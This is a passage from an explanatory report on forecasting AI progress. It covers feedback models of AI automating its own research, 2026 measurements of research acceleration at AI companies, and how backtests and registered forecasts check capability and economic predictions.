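Faster research also doesn't speed up everything that improves AI. Suppose computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is within the published range. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. If research becomes 3.6 times as fast, efficiency grows about 51-fold a year, but computing power grows only fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute then grows only twice as fast as before.

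### Models of the path to full automation

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) was an early attempt to represent this path in detail, and Epoch AI's GATE model later took the same approach. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of them and AI that can do 100%. The share of tasks automated and the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers determine how much research gets done. That research improves efficiency, which raises effective compute and so automates more tasks.

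In a simplified version of this feedback loop, suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the previous example. Without feedback, AI crosses the gap in 3.4 years. Now suppose the automated share of tasks rises evenly from 20% to 100% along the way, and each automated task runs ten times faster. The crossing then takes 2.2 years. Automating the last fifth of the tasks takes less than four months, compared with ten months without feedback. These figures ignore the fact that new ideas tend to get harder to find, which would slow the crossing.

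The fast finish depends on assuming that the tasks are spread evenly across the gap. If the last 5% of tasks needed a very different kind of ability, research would reach 6.9 times its speed without AI and then stop accelerating, possibly for years.

The AI Futures Project models two abilities, coding and research taste, instead of a long list of tasks. Its model first extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will become an "automated coder" that could replace a project's entire coding staff. The modellers have to guess what time horizon that requires. They then adjust the trend for slower growth in computing power or staff, for AI's help with the research, and for the possibility that later doublings of the time horizon come more easily. The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human at research taste, the ability to choose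 research directions and experiments and learn from the results. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because the project runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment.

Forecasts are sensitive to assumptions about partial automation. This model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model did, in significant part because the modellers had lowered their estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that point.

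Korinek and colleagues assume instead that research receives a fixed share of GDP, so if AI raises GDP by 5%, it also raises the research budget by 5%. Productivity that was growing by 1% a year would then grow by at most 1.05%. In the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but by 2030 it is only 0.6% higher. One reason is that physical tasks, the weak links here, still hold research back.

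In the model, new ideas make people more productive but don't improve AI, so that small effect is not evidence that AI will do little to speed up its own development. Korinek and colleagues write that any gains from self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into each scenario's assumptions about AI's abilities, and that their innovation effects are probably a lower bound. A forecaster who uses the model therefore has to include those gains in the assumed path of AI's abilities before running the economic calculation.

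### If some of the research stays human

Davidson's model and GATE assume that full automation needs a finite amount of effective compute, so it arrives as long as effective compute keeps growing. The AI Futures Project assumes that a long enough time horizon amounts to full automation of coding, and that research taste keeps improving until it matches the best human's. Korinek and colleagues' model doesn't need full automation, and neither does Jones's, where the automated share can be set at any level. METR staff have published a simpler model with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. With fixed proportions, the remaining 1% would eventually limit the speed-up to a factor of 100.

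The equation that Korinek and colleagues use for ideas shows why the last tasks are so important. The growth rate of the stock of ideas, *A*, is

*g* = *ν* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ*−1),

where *R* is the amount of research and *ν* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is how much extra research helps, and *φ* is below 1 because proportional gains get harder to find. Suppose, unlike in their model, that better ideas also produce better AI researchers, so that a 1% rise in *A* raises *R* by *k*%. Growth then speeds itself up only if

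*k* > (1 − *φ*) / *λ*.

Korinek and colleagues put the right-hand side at 2.86 for the economy as a whole, though the figure for AI research could be quite different. But if people must still do some of the work, *R* eventually approaches a ceiling and *k* falls towards zero. Partial automation can therefore produce a large burst of progress, but it can't sustain an explosion.

Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion either, because the remaining limits, such as computing power for experiments, may prevent one. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, progress stops accelerating even after AI has replaced all the human researchers. With one modeller's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it would take under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% after allowing for factors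 outside the model, such as automated hardware production.

### What companies and evaluators measured in 2026

By late 2026, forecasters had more than simulations to rely on. In September, Anthropic estimated how much of its own research Claude was leading. In October, Google DeepMind reported on its own pace of progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). On 5 November, METR published a study of Anthropic, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had earlier compared the cost of research by people and by AI (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments.

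| Evidence | Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work led by Claude | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led under human supervision | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| Google DeepMind's pace | Google DeepMind | Its internal capability index, and human involvement in code changes | No significant speed-up; about 88% of changes needed a person to steer or contribute |
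| Anthropic's pace | METR, with Anthropic's internal data | Growth in model capabilities, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Expenditure horizon | METR | The budget up to which AI working alone is cheaper than people at improving the training of a small language model | $0 to $3,300, depending on the model |
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | Computing power needed to make progress on eight open-ended AI research tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of 24 experts on each task |

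### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's study is the most direct evidence, because it measured the pace of progress and tried to estimate how much of it came from AI. The researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty.

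Taken at face value, these figures mean that Anthropic's pace of 2 is the old pace of 1 plus 0.8 from AI and 0.2 from other causes. Without AI, its pace would be 1.2, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. Since growth in training compute didn't speed up, research must have accelerated by more than that. Assuming the earlier growth rates for computing power and efficiency, and that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, research would have to run about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI.

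The work Claude leads can't explain a speed-up of that size on its own. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the work overall would go only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. AI would also have to make the other 74% about 1.7 times as fast by helping the people who lead it. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is a share of its current work, while the formula uses shares of the work as people did it before AI. But it agrees with Anthropic's statement to METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. A model that includes only fully automated tasks would leave out much of the effect.

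There are several reasons for caution about METR's estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement. METR also thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Zvi notes that the acceleration is much less clear from public models alone than when METR includes unreleased ones. An acceleration can also come from a single discovery. Epoch AI suggested this when it linked an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR itself thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

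Outsiders can't check whether AI caused the speed-up, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

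Anthropic's earlier estimate was lower, as its August risk report said the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR's doubling is relative to Anthropic's past pace, not its pace without AI, so both statements could be true. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR reviewed the August report and concluded that it understated the acceleration under way.

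### Why staff estimates are so much higher

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a median of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the October polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers.

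Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold gain, taken literally, should mean the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It considered a gain that large very unlikely. Surveys elsewhere give smaller figures, which vary with the wording of the question. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, the median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of what they produced. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

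Even a real twelvefold gain for each researcher would speed up the company by less than a factor of twelve. If half of a project's duration is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half twelve times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.85.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI has made code easier to produce, so researchers now use more of it for each result. Eight times the code would mean eight times the research only if research needed code in a fixed proportion to everything else. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried several standard economic models of how researchers substitute code for other inputs, and all of them implied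 that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's October report is the main evidence against a general speed-up. Its capability index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. When Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

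The October report should carry more weight than the interview on whether progress has accelerated, because it is based on measurement rather than judgement. But AI may be helping even if the pace is steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might slow without AI's help. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later models in mind, since Google DeepMind released several that autumn. Anthropic may be further along, so a forecaster shouldn't apply its doubling to the whole industry.

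### AI researchers working alone

METR's expenditure horizon has the advantage of counting everything in dollars, including staff time, experiments and the cost of running the AI. METR applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, and gave AI agents up to $10,000 per attempt.

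GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no real speedup, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The best horizon was $3,300, far below the estimated $250,000 of human effort behind the record. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI's ideas usable, but many only adjusted settings. The agents started from a program that experts had already optimised heavily, so they might do better on a newer problem. The test did not include newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, or teams of people and AI.

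TasteVal gives a much more favourable picture of a later model, Opus 5.5. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test separated research taste from coding. Efficiency with computing power has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that taste is harder to automate than coding and that experiments will be the bottleneck. If AI needs less than half the computing power to learn the same thing, that bottleneck is weaker than it looks. But TasteVal's eight tasks can't show whether Opus 5.5 could choose a good direction for a whole laboratory. McCandlish also reports METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

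### When a forecast can leave the feedback out

How much a forecast errs by ignoring the feedback loop depends mostly on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a forecast assumes that the pace of AI progress will double every year, as Anthropic's roughly did over the past year. If 20% of research never speeds up, the pace can't exceed 5 times what it would be without AI, or about 2.5 times a pace that has already doubled. There may be no such limit if AI automates all of the research.

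| Years ahead | Progress at a constant pace | Pace doubles yearly up to 2.5 times today's | Pace doubles yearly without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year's worth | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.4 | 44.7 |

A one-year forecast that assumes a constant pace misses about five months of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the real horizon would be 2.8 times as long as the forecast. This error is large for predicting a benchmark score but tolerable for many economic questions, such as how many companies will use abilities that AI already has. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this, so a constant pace is best treated as the low end of the range.

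A two-year forecast needs to include how much AI speeds up AI research, but whether that research will ever be fully automated hardly matters over that period. A partial-capability model can include the speed-up as a measured rate of acceleration with a range around it. Modellers should avoid counting the speed-up twice, since a trend fitted to 2026 data already includes some of AI's contribution.

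Forecasts of AI progress more than about three years ahead depend increasingly on whether people remain necessary for some part of the research. No measurement from 2026 settles that, so a forecast for 2030 should include at least one path in which the pace levels off and one in which it doesn't. Estimates of when human-level generality will arrive, even short-term ones, should also include both kinds of path, because a small chance of very fast progress can determine the early part of the range.

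Fields that depend on physical experiments are a partial exception. Drug development still needs laboratories, patients and time, so faster AI research may change the tools long before it changes how often new medicines appear. Someone forecasting drug approvals over five years could reasonably use a simple trend for AI's abilities and put more effort into estimating how long trials take. In software or mathematics, where AI can do nearly all the tasks and a computer can check much of the work, leaving out the feedback for five years would probably ruin the forecast.

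## Checking capability forecasts against what happened

A model of AI progress can include all the right drivers and still get the dates wrong. Validating it requires comparing its predictions with results not used to build it. People use "validation" for three tests of very different strength: fit to past data, backtests, and forecasts registered before the event.

A curve's good fit to past data is weak evidence for its forecasts, because many curves can pass through the same points. Suppose AI's time horizon was 1, 2 and 4 hours in three successive years. A curve that doubles every year fits perfectly, and so does ½*n*² − ½*n* + 1, where *n* is the number of the year. Their forecasts are 8 and 7 hours for year 4, but 512 and 46 hours for year 10.

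In a backtest, the modeller fits the model only to data up to a past date and compares its predictions with what came later. This exposes curves that merely follow the quirks of old data. But the modeller usually knows what came later, and may settle on a formula or starting date that happens to predict it well.

A registered forecast avoids this because the forecaster publishes it, with a date and a rule for judging it, before anyone knows the outcome. If it includes probabilities, others can also check its calibration, meaning whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. However, a three-year forecast takes three years to test.

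### The cost of 62 technologies

One of the best examples of a backtest comes from outside AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas for the cost of one unit, *y*. The three simplest were:

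- Moore's law: *y* = *B*e^(−*mt*)
- Wright's law: *y* = *Bx*^(−*w*)
- Goddard's law: *y* = *Bq*^(−*s*)

Here *t* is time, *x* is the industry's total production to date and *q* is its annual production. The other letters are constants, which differ between technologies. The remaining formulas modified Wright's law by combining it with Moore's or Goddard's, or by adding a one-year delay.

For each technology, the researchers chose a past year, fitted every formula to the data from before it, and predicted the cost in each later year. They repeated this from other starting years. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so predicting twice the actual cost counted the same as predicting half.

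The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind, but its forecasts used the true production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, the forecast for solar electricity in 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five. AI forecasts would be more useful if they also included the expected error for each number of years ahead.

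Moore's and Wright's laws did almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in nearly every industry. If *x* = *A*e^(*gt*), Moore's law becomes

*y* ∝ *x*^(−*m*/*g*),

which is Wright's law. The backtest therefore couldn't show whether costs fell because of experience or simply with time. AI forecasters have the same problem, because the computing power used in training has also grown exponentially. A forecast based on computing power and one based on the calendar will mostly agree until that growth changes, which is when it matters most which of them is right.

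The differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas. If the same is true of AI abilities, a modeller may gain more by giving each ability its own range of error than by looking for the best curve. However, the evidence covers costs instead of abilities, and it includes only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data, so it leaves out those that failed early.

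### Predicting agent benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran a similar backtest on 38 language models. They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier ones. They compared six ways of predicting the best scores on six benchmarks. Two predicted the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general index and then converted it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The index was either the first principal component of scores across benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is calculated from users' votes between pairs of answers.

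| Typical error, in percentage points | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main component of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings, which were available for nearly all leading models, to forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-Bench Verified contains real software problems, Cybench contains cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of human experts.

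They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple setup and for agents whose developers had worked hard on prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with their simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. The table compares their forecasts with the medians from a survey of 421 people and the best scores at the end of 2025, both from Epoch AI.

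| Benchmark | Forecast, simple setup | Forecast, best setup | Survey median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best-setup forecasts are the fairer comparison because record scores come from developers who have tried hard to achieve them. These forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, a typical error of about 12 points. The backtest's error was somewhat smaller, at 9.5 points, as expected since some of its windows covered only two months.

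The RE-Bench forecast was far too low, as Pimpale and colleagues had warned it might be. They had little data from strong setups, and their method left out the gains from models that reason at length before answering. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI passed that score about a year early but still within the interval. Because the interval was nearly eight years wide, this is only weak evidence for the method.

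The survey respondents were reasonably well calibrated. Depending on the benchmark, 70–87% of their 80% ranges contained the result, although fewer than half gave a usable range. Other groups have done much worse. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

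### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026 and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

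Todd had joined an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most other forecasts for both tests were even lower. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most people expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. His forecast of six hours looked about right in October.

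The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a similar example from late 2025. The panel's median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

The largest errors concerned new mathematics. Todd reports that more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd also reports that AI solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium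 problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The 2026 results are consistent with that forecast, but most of those experts probably expected to wait much longer. A probability for each year would have made their forecast easier to judge.

Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI but were far too optimistic about green technology, so their error on AI doesn't simply reflect a habit of underestimating technology. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, which had 169 participants. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to what AI went on to achieve on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

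Earlier AI forecasts were not always too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed predictions for 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

### Trend lines as a minimum standard

A progress model should at least beat a simple extension of the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters didn't, and they also lost to an algorithm that assumed nothing would change. Both baselines benefited from questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend extension.

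A later forecast concerned AI's own skill at forecasting, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. In October 2025 the best AI system was 0.017 points behind superforecasters, and AI had improved by 0.015 points in the previous year. At that rate AI would catch up in 0.017/0.015 = 1.13 years, so Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* forecast parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

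AI probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The trend line had projected parity about four months later, and July was well within its interval. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028. Beating superforecasters is harder than matching them, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable, but the trend line appears to have been the better guide.

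### Forecasters who expected more than happened

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described an unusually fast path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by estimating how fast each measure had moved relative to their prediction. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

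AI 2027's forecasts erred in both directions. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. Most of its descriptions of AI agents were accurate, including that the agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

The 65% also depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over separate predictions instead of categories gives 75%. Time horizons progressed at 104% of the pace predicted by one version of their model, and at 66% of the pace predicted by the version they had published as a graph, which contained an error. Modellers could avoid such ambiguity by publishing the code and the scoring rule with the forecast.

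### One index or several abilities

Nobody appears to have tested whether forecasts built on separate abilities beat forecasts built on one index. The closest test is a backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, which made predictions from release dates. Using a general index as an intermediate step gave better predictions than fitting each benchmark separately. But the backtest did not include a model with several abilities, and most of its benchmarks were question-and-answer tests with a lot in common.

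Some evidence suggests that a single index hides important differences. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made ten predictions about games, logistics, video, game design and maths. For each field she chose one achievement she thought about 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one she thought about 20% likely, so she expected about five of the ten to come true.

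In mid-August, Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was well ahead of her predictions in maths, a bit ahead in games and game design, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video. AI had solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but she found no documented case of an AI agent organising a child's birthday party from start to finish. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she expected, but applying that figure to every field would have made her logistics forecast worse.

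Separate forecasts can still be less accurate than a single one when data are scarce. Suppose AI's growth rates in five fields typically differ from their average by 0.5 doublings a year. Using one rate for all five ignores these differences, but estimating each rate separately leaves less data for each estimate. A modeller can compromise by moving each field's estimate part of the way towards the average, and moving it further when the data are poor.

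| Typical error in the growth rate, doublings a year | Field estimates uncertain by 0.8 | Field estimates uncertain by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all fields | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| A separate rate for each field | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Separate rates, moved towards the average | 0.52 | 0.27 |

When the data are poor, one shared rate works better than five separate ones, even though the fields differ, but separate rates work better with better data. A compromise between the two works best in both cases. Nagy and colleagues took a similar approach when they modelled errors, treating each technology as a variation on a common pattern.

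A proper test for AI would give all three kinds of model only the data available up to a past date and have them predict the same later results. It would need to include fields such as robotics and office work, because an index based mostly on maths and code is likely to predict results well on other tests of maths and code. The modellers would also have to choose the abilities and the tests before looking at the later results.

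### Why the record is hard to interpret

Benchmarks often become too easy before long-term forecasts come due. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. The only way to check a five-year forecast may then be to note that AI reached the maximum score early. Saturation also hides the size of errors. If two forecasters expect 95% and 99% on a test that AI soon masters, their forecasts look similar even if they disagree greatly about harder problems.

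Forecasters also favour questions with clear answers. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Todd's most dramatic examples are maths and programming tests, where a computer can check the answers. Even if forecasters have underestimated progress on such tasks, that doesn't establish that they have underestimated AI's progress at managing people or planning a wedding.

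Developers can aim their training at a benchmark, so a forecast that gets the score right may still misjudge the ability. Epoch AI notes that many laboratories optimise their models for SWE-Bench Verified. Some forecasters expected a higher score for this reason, but the result was below their median. Sarma and colleagues point out that test questions can also leak into training data, which makes a model score higher than it would on new problems.

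Small tests add random error. A reader commenting on the institute's report about LiveCodeBench Pro pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct answers. One more correct answer would have raised its score by nearly 7 percentage points. Todd's figure of 53% for the same period would mean eight correct answers if it refers to the same problems.

Many forecasts also rely on the same few sources, especially METR's time horizons and Epoch's data. If a change in METR's method moves the trend, several apparently independent models will move with it. Sarma and colleagues found no independent validation of the most influential models and recommended that organisations without a stake in the forecasts check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo were open about their mistakes, but they still had to decide which of their own predictions to count and how.

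The record is also so short that hindsight can change a backtest's result by influencing the choice of starting score. In late 2024 the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% within weeks, and a year later it was 40.7%. If a forecaster assumes that the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor every year, starting from 2% gives a forecast of 96% for the end of 2026, while starting from 24% gives 60%. Someone who already knows that AI reached 94% can easily justify starting from 2%, which makes the backtest look very accurate.

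### What repeated errors tell a modeller to change

One forecast that turns out too low is weak evidence against a model, but several in a row are much stronger. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. They were not independent, because progress in language models contributed to all of them. But even if they were as closely linked as possible, the chance could not have been higher than 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. The superforecasters were therefore probably using a model that was too pessimistic, rather than just being unlucky.

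The way errors change over time helps show why a forecast was wrong. If a forecaster expects time horizons to double every six months and they double every four, the forecast is too low by a factor of two after one year and four after two. If the growth rate is right but the starting point is out of date, the forecast stays too low by the same factor. Some survey respondents used an outdated starting point for SWE-Bench Verified, a score of 55% when the record was already about 72%.

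Todd attributes his errors mainly to misjudging the growth rate. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also gave too little weight to further acceleration. Another mistake was misjudging gains at low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected these mistakes.

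In April 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) raised its estimate of the growth rate after several months of faster-than-expected progress. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four, which raises the predicted horizon about threefold over two years. He also reduced the horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years of work to one. Together with new data, these changes moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

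A model with otherwise sound assumptions can be decades off if its growth rate is wrong. In 2020 Cotra estimated when AI would match people, based on how much computing power this would take and how fast the supply was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her main assumptions held up remarkably well, but that her central date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. For example, suppose AI needs a trillion times more effective compute to match people. Reaching that level would take 20 years if effective compute grew fourfold a year, but only 12 if it grew tenfold. Modellers should therefore check each input against new data instead of waiting to see whether the final date was right.

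Forecasters can also react too strongly to recent results. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of AI research becoming fully automated before 2028, partly because progress in 2025 hadn't been unusually fast. After several models in a row exceeded expectations, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* updated in the opposite direction. That update focused on software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources. A modeller who made the same correction should raise the growth rate for those tasks first, and wait for evidence from other kinds of work before raising theirs.

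## Checking economic forecasts against usage, productivity and jobs

Each estimate in an economic forecast needs its own test, because the total can be right even if every estimate behind it is wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects that AI can affect 40% of tasks, that people use it for 10% of that work, and that each use cuts costs by 30%. Multiplying the three gives a saving of 1.2%. The true figures might be 20%, 40% and 15%, which also give 1.2%. If people later used AI for all the tasks it can affect, the forecaster would predict a saving of 12%, but the true saving would be 3%.

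### Predicted exposure and observed use

Many forecasts rely on exposure ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. In a common version of the score, a task counts in full if a chatbot alone is enough, and half if extra software would have to be built first. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of the first kind and four of the second, scores 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 40%. By these ratings, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

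Korinek and colleagues instead start their scenarios from actual use. Their measure comes from Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who built it from records of Claude use. It is the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude at work. Tasks on which Claude only assists a person count half. If an occupation had ten equally long tasks, and people handed one to Claude and used it as an assistant on another, the occupation would score 15%. The average is 22% in cognitive occupations, 1% in all others and 14% overall.

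Both measures show exposure concentrated in office and professional work, so the 2023 ratings got the broad pattern right. The level of exposure is harder to check. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture estimate that AI can automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs*. The 14% figure is deliberately conservative, since it ignores tasks with little use and covers only one company's product. It also combines two steps of the calculation, what AI can do and whether people use it. A task that AI can do counts as unexposed if people don't use AI for it, so low adoption can be mistaken for a limit on ability.

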